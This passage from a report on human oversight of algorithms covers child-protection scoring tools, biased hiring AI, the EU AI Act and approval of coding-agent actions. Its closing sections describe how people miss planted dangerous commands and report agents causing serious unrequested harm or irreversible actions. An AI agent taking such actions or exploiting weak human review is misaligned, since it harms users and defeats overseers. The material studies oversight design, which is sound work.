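The two Allegheny studies have conflicting implications for how much discretion a county should give its workers. Workers narrowed the tool's gap by using their discretion, but the tool seems to have narrowed the workers' gap largely through a default that limited that discretion. Neither study shows how strong the default should be.

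### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, assigned access to a tool at random, which avoided the problems of before-and-after comparisons. The tool came from a team led by Vaithianathan and gave the same kind of score as the Allegheny tool, but it made no recommendation and set no default. It used mainly the family's history and did not have access to the current allegation.

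In this county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports. They read the allegation aloud, look up the score and talk until they agree. In a 17-month trial that began in November 2020 and covered 4,681 children, the software showed the scores for some households and withheld them for others. When the score was available, the teams wrote it down in at least 73 percent of cases.

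The researchers measured harm from hospital records because the agency's records depend partly on whom it investigates. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores the teams could see (p = 0.046). Their hospital admissions for injury were 21 percent lower, at about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17 (p = 0.068). The 95 percent interval for that difference, calculated from the published standard error, runs from 43 percent fewer admissions to 2 percent more.

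This evidence is promising but not yet secure. All six components moved in the right direction, and several other ways of combining them gave similar results. But Grimon and Mills had registered only the components in advance, not the index. The most striking result, a 60 percent fall in the share of children with the worst one percent of index scores, was also not in the registered plan. They found no clear change in new reports or removals, though the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

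The teams got these results by choosing differently among children with similar scores, not by following the score. They investigated about 30 percent of children with or without the score, and they investigated high-scoring children no more often when they could see it. Investigators found existing injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the teams had the score, compared with 6 percent when they did not. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also had less harm afterwards when the teams had the score, by 0.06 standard deviations, a difference of borderline significance. No investigation followed those reports, so the difference suggests that the teams had become better at telling which children were safe.

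### What the teams talked about

Grimon and Mills think the score freed the teams from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what was new in the report. The teams' notes give this some support. When the score was available, mentions of siblings or custody rose by 4.1 percentage points (p = 0.059), and words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", rose by 4.3 points (p = 0.039). The reduction in harm came almost entirely from the half of reports whose notes showed signs of uncertainty, such as a question mark or the word "unclear".

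The notes are weak evidence for the explanation. A separate analysis used the topics in the notes to predict whether a team had seen the score, and its predictions were only slightly better than a coin toss. The researchers also chose the word groups to match how they expected the tool to change attention, and a mention of custody in a note does not show that custody affected the decision. They acknowledge that any number on the screen might have helped by reminding the teams to consider the family's history. A trial that showed some teams a plain summary of the history, without a score, could distinguish between these explanations.

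If the explanation is right, the advice was useful because it covered the information in the model and left people more time for side information, which the model lacked. The radiologists had nearly the opposite experience with AI estimates based on the same image they were reading. The Colorado workers also knew which facts the score came from, and their training included examples of when not to follow it, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which requires an investigation even if the family has no history and a low score.

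The results on race are much weaker than those on harm. Among children with below-average scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children 60 percentage points more often than others, and this difference largely disappeared when teams had the tool. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. The gaps in harm between demographic groups also appeared to shrink, but the change was not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for these gaps, which the authors later traced to a problem with a statistical command.

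### The simulated comparison with full automation

The trial had no group of children whose cases the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires some investigations regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the result of such decisions by taking the children whose scores the teams had not seen and assuming that the county investigated the 30 percent with the highest scores.

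Where the algorithm and the teams would have made the same choice, the child's actual outcome stands. Where the teams investigated and the algorithm would not have, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit, which favours the algorithm. Where the algorithm would have investigated a child whom the teams left alone, they set the child's harm to

max(y − R, H),

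where y is the harm that occurred, R is the assumed benefit of an investigation, and H is the lowest possible score, meaning no hospital visits of these kinds. They then repeated the calculation for a range of values of R.

Teams with the tool did slightly better than this generous version of automation unless an investigation reduced harm by more than one standard deviation. That would be a very large benefit, about twice the difference in harm between children who went into foster care and those who did not. But the difference between the teams and the simulated algorithm was never statistically significant, so the abstract's claim that people and the algorithm together "would outperform" automation is too strong for harm. The evidence on who gets investigated is firmer. The algorithm alone would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams working without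 the tool did.

A second calculation concerns a default like Allegheny's. Among children who scored 20 but whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams could not see the score, and only 0.1 above when they could. This difference is also of borderline significance (p = 0.070). A rule that forced investigations at 20 might therefore have helped teams without the tool, but would have added little once they had it.

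The automated alternative in this simulation was a simple statistical model that did not use the allegation as an input, so a better model might still outperform the teams. Grimon and Mills also tested a hypothetical rule that used perfect predictions of each child's future harm. It beat the teams only if investigations were worth more than half a standard deviation.

### Recruiters and lenders with a discriminatory AI

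The European Commission's research service tested whether professionals correct an AI that discriminates. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

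About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that left out gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that used both, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning had no detectable effect on how closely people followed the advice. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, says that overseers were "just as likely to follow advice" from either AI. They did not follow either one closely. When one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, slightly above chance. Most would have earned more by always accepting the recommendation. Gaudeul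 and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

Even weak influence changed who was chosen. Without an AI, participants slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also led participants to discriminate against Italian applicants. Advice that rarely changes a decision can have this effect if it always favours the same group. For example, if people would choose the woman in 52 percent of mixed pairs, and the advice switches their choice from the woman to the man in one pair in 20, the women's share falls to 47 percent.

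Participants also tended to choose the applicants they had said they favoured before the task. These preferences influenced their choices by about the same amount in all three groups, with either AI or none. The experiment therefore found no sign that a fair AI makes prejudice more effective. Some theorists had worried that it might, because a biased person could start from its accurate grades and then adjust them precisely in the preferred direction.

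In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals tended to see their job as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and complained that they never found out whether their choices had been right.

A newer University of Washington experiment found a stronger effect. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and co-authors (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI. Without AI recommendations, or with ones that favoured no racial group, people chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, people did too, in up to 90 percent of cases. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand made people up to 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype.

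The résumés were of similar quality, so following the AI never meant rejecting an obviously better candidate. Each choice was defensible on its own, and the bias was visible only across all the choices. The 90 percent figure is therefore not directly comparable with the Commission's 55 percent, which comes from applicants who also differed in age, education, income and interview score.

### Why the results differ

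Part of the contrast comes from different definitions of success. Cheng and colleagues ask whether workers using the tool made less unequal decisions than the tool alone would have. The Commission's participants almost certainly met that standard too, since they rejected so much of the discriminatory AI's advice. The Commission asks whether discrimination disappeared, a test the Allegheny workers failed because a seven-point gap remained. An organisation should decide which comparison it cares about before it describes its human oversight as working.

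The settings also differed in several ways at once.

| Setting | What people knew that the model did not | Power to disagree | Preparation | What depended on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline | The call, and the correct records during the fault | Supervisor decides, and must approve dismissing the highest-risk reports | Many had screened calls before the tool existed | Real families |
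| Colorado trial | The current allegation | Team decides, with no default | Examples of when not to follow the score | Real families |
| Commission experiment | Nothing more about the applicants | Free choice | Professional experience and a warning about bias | Participants' pay |
| University of Washington experiment | Little, since candidates were of similar quality | Free choice | Practice not needed for the task | No real hires |

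Freedom to disagree is not enough to ensure that people correct wrong or unfair recommendations, because people in both hiring experiments could choose whomever they liked. Professional experience combined with a warning is not enough either, since the Commission's participants had both. The bail judges had side information and their decisions had real consequences, but most of their overrides still made matters worse.

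The effect of pay is harder to judge. The Commission paid participants for choosing applicants who performed well, not for fairness, and its generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the other AI. Correcting the bias could therefore have cost participants money. But they were already giving up money by ignoring good advice from both AIs, perhaps without realising it, so pay probably explains little of what they did.

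The most plausible explanation is that the screeners had specific reasons to reject individual scores, such as a child already being in custody or a recently closed investigation, and that these rejections together narrowed the racial gap. A recruiter with the same six facts as the AI had no such reason in any single case. To correct the bias, she would have had to track how many women she had rejected, or deliberately adjust each of the AI's grades to offset its gender bias.

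The evidence is consistent with this account but does not establish it, because the child-protection workers also had real responsibility for the outcome, colleagues to consult and long experience of the task. The two agencies may also be unusual, since both gave researchers access to their records, and an agency whose staff approved every score would have less reason to do so.

An experiment could separate two of these explanations. All recruiters would use the same discriminatory AI. A random half would also get a relevant fact about each applicant that the AI lacked, such as a reference from a former employer, and an independently chosen half would have to defend their shortlist to a colleague. If specific information matters more, the references should reduce discrimination even among recruiters who don't have to defend their shortlist. If responsibility matters more, having to defend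 the shortlist should reduce discrimination even without the references.

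## Giving overseers the time, authority and information to act

The child-protection workers who corrected wrong scores could listen to the call, open the family's records and ask a supervisor to approve a dismissal. An organisation that wants its own staff to correct errors has to arrange similar access to information and a way to get decisions approved, because appointing someone as the overseer does not provide these.

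Gaube and colleagues offer a framework for doing so that has two layers. The *task layer* contains the work, and the *oversight layer* contains the people and tools that monitor it. The organisation describes each layer by writing down that layer's task, technology, people and rules. One person can belong to both layers. A radiologist who uses a tool to read a scan works in the task layer, and she joins the oversight layer when she corrects the tool or reports that it keeps making the same mistake.

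The oversight layer usually needs to be split again, into three types. In *real-time oversight*, people correct individual outputs before they do harm. In *systemic oversight*, they review results in bulk and retrain or redesign the system. In *compliance oversight*, they enforce laws and contracts. People in each group repeatedly monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene.

### The template filled in for a hotline

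Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a blank template. For a hotline like Allegheny County's, the task layer consists of the decision whether to investigate, the score and its known gaps, the screeners and supervisors, and the law they work under. The risks are leaving a child in danger and investigating a family needlessly.

The table fills in the oversight layer. Its entries are suggestions for such a hotline and do not describe Allegheny's own practice.

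| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Correct the recommendation on one report | Find faults and disparities across reports | Enforce the law and county policy |
| People | Screener and supervisor | Data analyst and engineer | Official outside the hotline's management |
| Technology | Score, full records, override button | Dashboard of scores, overrides and outcomes by group | Sampled case files, record of changes to the tool |
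| Time and rules | Enough minutes for each report, with no speed target | Fixed hours each week, direct contact with the developer | Quarterly review, reports to the county's leaders |
| Monitor | The call, the records, the score | Missing inputs, shifting scores, reasons for overrides | Complaints, and whether anyone acted on warnings |
| Assess risk | Could a missing fact or the family's interest change the decision? | Has a fault or a gap passed a limit set in advance? | Does the problem break a law or a policy? |
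| Decide | Professional judgement, with a second opinion if two people disagree | Written limits | Legal standards |
| Intervene | Override, make another call, report a pattern | Repair data, retrain, switch off the recommendation | Order a change or suspend the tool |

The columns depend on each other. During Allegheny's database fault, a screener could notice that one family's history was missing, but only someone with access to many scores could find out how far the fault had spread. Gaube and colleagues give a similar example, in which a system scores recorded job interviews. A hiring manager might notice one garbled transcript, but a technician can check whether the software garbles the speech of non-native English speakers more often, and has the authority to stop it.

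Filling in the hiring template also exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other, which is useful to know before launch. But the evidence for the template is thin, because Gaube and colleagues applied it to four examples themselves and did not test whether it reduces harm.

### Rare errors and false alarms

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 1 percent are wrong. A reviewer catches 70 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the good outputs. She raises

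10 × 0.70 + 990 × 0.05 = 7 + 49.5 ≈ 57 flags.

Only seven of the flags, or about one in eight, are real errors, and three errors get past her.

If each flag immediately reversed the output, she would correct seven errors and create about 50, so the number of wrong outputs would rise from ten to about 53. This would be worthwhile only if each error she caught was more than seven times as bad as each one she created. A flag should therefore normally lead to a second look. If an equally skilled colleague independently checked the 57 flagged outputs, and the organisation changed only those they both flagged, about eight wrong outputs would remain, which is a small improvement for a lot of work.

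Telling the reviewer to be more suspicious increases false alarms. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as *signal detection*, in which a person gathers evidence until it passes her threshold for acting. Under the standard version of that model, with normally distributed evidence, the same reviewer could catch nine of the ten errors by lowering her threshold, but she would also flag about 186 good outputs instead of 50. Better information helps more. If access to the original records meant she flagged only 1 percent of good outputs and still caught seven errors, she would raise 17 flags, seven of them correct.

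The arithmetic covers only wrong predictions, so the organisation has to count overrides made for a family's sake separately.

### How many cases an hour

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants from psychology and computer science oversaw an AI that marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for mistakes the AI was prone to make, or to concentrate on borderline marks. The workshops were small and explored what the work was like, so they do not show which approach catches the most errors.

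A manager can set the caseload by first timing careful reviews. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, the Allegheny hotline's 80 daily decisions would take 16 hours to review and would require three supervisors, each reviewing for up to six hours. A single supervisor reviewing for six hours would have four and a half minutes per report. The calculation should also allow for fatigue.

When time is short, it is usually better to check fewer cases properly. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example can check only 200 of the 1,000 outputs. A random 200 contain two errors on average, and she catches 1.4 of them. If analysts can identify 200 outputs that contain six of the ten errors, she catches about four. She should still spend some of her time on a random sample, as in a deferral system.

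### Who may override, and what it costs them

Gaube and colleagues list what a person needs in order to intervene, including permission, skill, a correct understanding of the situation and willingness to act. Organisations can easily grant permission and then discourage people from using it. Suppose a reviewer handles 20 cases an hour and can accept a recommendation with one click, but has to fill in a three-minute form to override one. Four overrides would take 12 minutes, a fifth of her hour, and make it harder for her to meet a target for cases closed, even though overriding is part of her job.

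The county can count the form as part of her workload and keep it to one choice and one line of text. It can also ask for a reason for a random tenth of acceptances, so that agreeing with the machine is not always quicker. Managers should not set a target for the override rate or rank people by it, because that would push people to invent or suppress disagreements.

The screener who takes the call should be able to stop the default from taking effect, even if a supervisor makes the final decision. Someone also needs the authority to suspend the tool for all cases. If screeners report five missing histories in one morning and the analyst can only file a ticket with the developer, the screeners will keep working with bad scores for the rest of the week.

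An override log is of little use unless someone reads it and can act on it. Reports of missing facts should go to the analyst, reports of faulty data to the engineer, and repeated objections on behalf of families to whoever sets the county's policy. The people who wrote the entries should hear what was done about them, or they will have little reason to continue.

### Planted errors and checks in bulk

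A log cannot reveal errors that everyone missed. To measure what share of errors people catch, an organisation can plant known errors and count the ones they report. Estimating a detection rate of about 70 percent to within ten percentage points takes roughly 80 planted errors. Without planted errors, at a natural error rate of 1 percent, the hotline would take 8,000 outputs, or 100 days of decisions, to produce 80 errors, and the county would still have to find them all some other way.

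Planted errors must never reach a real decision. A hospital can attach a wrong finding to an old scan and withdraw it after the radiologist responds. On a hotline, fictional reports would take time away from real children, so recorded calls in a training session are safer. People may be more alert in training, though, and the test would then overstate how well they catch errors on the job.

Test errors should also resemble the ones the person is there to catch. Misspelt names and impossible ages test attention. A recording of a caller mentioning that a violent former partner has returned tests whether the screener uses information the model lacks. A report about a family whose last investigation closed a week ago tests whether a supervisor notices a reason to spare them another.

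The number of cases determines how often it is worth checking for disparities between groups. Suppose supervisors spare 20 percent of recently investigated families in one group and 30 percent in another. An analyst needs about 290 such families from each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If ten from each group come in every week, that takes 29 weeks. A monthly chart would mostly show noise, so a month with no visible disparity would be very weak evidence that none exists.

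### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems, which include some uses of AI in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the rule as it stood on 27 July 2026, providers (the companies that develop the systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

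The system must let its overseers, as appropriate, understand its abilities and limits, detect malfunctions and interpret its output. They must be able to disregard or reverse that output "in any particular situation" and to halt the system safely. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or bodies, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

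The right to disregard an output could be used for more than correcting predictions, since an official could accept a risk score as accurate and still set it aside to protect a fundamental right that the model does not represent. But the article sets no maximum caseload or minimum detection rate, so each organisation has to work out what effective oversight means.

Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly. They argue that it places the duty on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. Only the system's provider must make overseers aware of the bias, while many of its causes lie in the workplace of the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign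 oversight to people with the necessary skills, but not to make those people aware of the bias.

Enforcement will also be difficult. To prove that an official relied too much on a machine, a court would need to know what an unbiased official would have decided, and many decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the law to refer to current research on automation bias. That would help, because the failed warning in the Commission's hiring and lending experiment suggests that awareness alone is a weak remedy.

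These duties are not yet in force, because the EU postponed them in summer 2026, shortly before they were due to apply on 2 August. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* applies them from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those in education and asylum. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date for the end of the main roll-out.

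The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the change. It also softens a separate duty on training. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, rather than ensure that staff know enough. An organisation that wants competent overseers will have to set its own, higher standard.

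### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. He objects that they assume people can catch an algorithm's faults, when the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot. He also argues that requiring oversight does harm, because it reassures the public and so lets an agency adopt a flawed system that it would otherwise have had to defend. If the system fails, front-line officials are blamed instead of the people who chose it.

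Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The justification would then need democratic review and approval.

People sometimes do what the policies assume, as Allegheny's workers did, and these successes are evidence against the general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. They don't justify assuming that a particular office can, because most of the bail judges did the opposite, and researchers had to study thousands of decisions to establish that the workers succeeded.

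Another reply is that approval before launch cannot replace a person who judges individual cases. No legislature can know that a caseworker closed an investigation of the same family last week. If Green's review led an agency to drop the supervisor, the family would lose the only person able to act on that fact. His proposal works better as a condition for relying on human oversight than as a substitute for it. Democratic review could also become a formality, as clicking an approval button can.

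Green is right about who should bear the burden of proof. Johannes Walter, an economist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." Gaube and colleagues also accept that oversight can be merely symbolic and that overseers can become scapegoats. A county could respond by setting a minimum number of planted errors its staff must catch and publishing how many they do catch. If staff fell below the minimum for two quarters in a row, the county would switch off the recommendation until it had fixed the problem.

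### Approving an agent's actions

An AI *agent* can use tools to act, for instance by running code or sending messages. Its overseer often has to approve an action, such as deleting a file, instead of judging a prediction. She may have information the agent lacks, perhaps that a colleague still needs the file.

The most detailed public data concern Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It originally asked permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this led to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

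The 97 percent figure is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. An experiment with planted errors is a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Testers rejected 13.6 percent of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

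An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers stopped only six that it would have allowed, so requiring approval from both a person and the check would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. The company has a commercial interest in the result, and the testers had less reason to care because they were not working on their own projects. The planted commands were also obviously dangerous. The experiment shows that people are poor at spotting rare, obvious dangers in a long run of requests, but it provides little evidence about commands that only someone with the user's knowledge would recognize as harmful.

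Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

### From approving to interrupting

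Experienced users supervise differently. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which people interrupted the agent rose from 5 to about 9 percent. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

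Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, a technology news site, is less convinced and points out that interruptions rise only slightly. Some increase would be expected anyway, since people who no longer get approval requests have to interrupt to change anything. The data also do not show how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented.

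People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of a sample of 500,000 interruptions that Claude itself classified. These people were adding side information while the work was under way, and a yes-or-no request for permission gives them no obvious way to do that.

Users also examine plans more closely than single commands. They reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. Some users may just have changed their minds, but a plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve, so a person can object to the aim before any work begins.

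Interrupting an agent doesn't help once it has sent an email or deleted the only copy of a database. Anthropic estimates that about 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible. At that rate, a job with 500 actions would include four irreversible ones. An overseer would need eight minutes to check those four for two minutes each, compared with about 42 minutes to glance at all 500 for five seconds each. The time saved depends on the software correctly identifying which actions are irreversible, and many small reversible changes can still add up to serious damage.

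This suggests combining an automated check on every action with human review of the plan and of the few irreversible steps. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Organisations can also set rules that auto mode must always enforce, which suits values they can state in advance, such as keeping clients' data inside the company.

The agent can also ask questions. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Relying on the agent to ask has the same weakness as deferral, because it has no reason to ask about a file if everything it has read makes that file look unimportant.

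### Confirmation bias in people who judge AI output

People who check an AI's answers often start out believing it is probably right. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well people judge a model they know is usually, but not always, right.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave an answer, questioned a language model from 2023 for as long as they liked, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, but the model alone was right 75 percent of the time. The published figures imply that they rejected about 100 of the model's 576 right answers and corrected 72 of its 192 wrong ones. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had given the right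 answer when they questioned it.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, and their stated probabilities were further from the truth. The chance of a £6 bonus made no significant difference. Showing arguments for both answers is therefore more promising where a missed error is much worse than a false alarm.

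In the second study, people checked a model's long answers by searching online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. An organisation should therefore be wary of treating a reviewer's research, or her confidence afterwards, as evidence that an output is right.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had beaten both the model and people alone. They concluded that the participants probably did well partly because they knew things the model did not, and that this advantage shrinks as models improve. Reviewers who have only general knowledge and a transcript will therefore add less over time. Reviewers who know something about the particular case may still add a lot, but Anthropic could not measure this with its planted commands. A test could measure it by asking the agent's user to approve an ordinary-looking command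 to delete a folder that a colleague had asked her that morning to keep.
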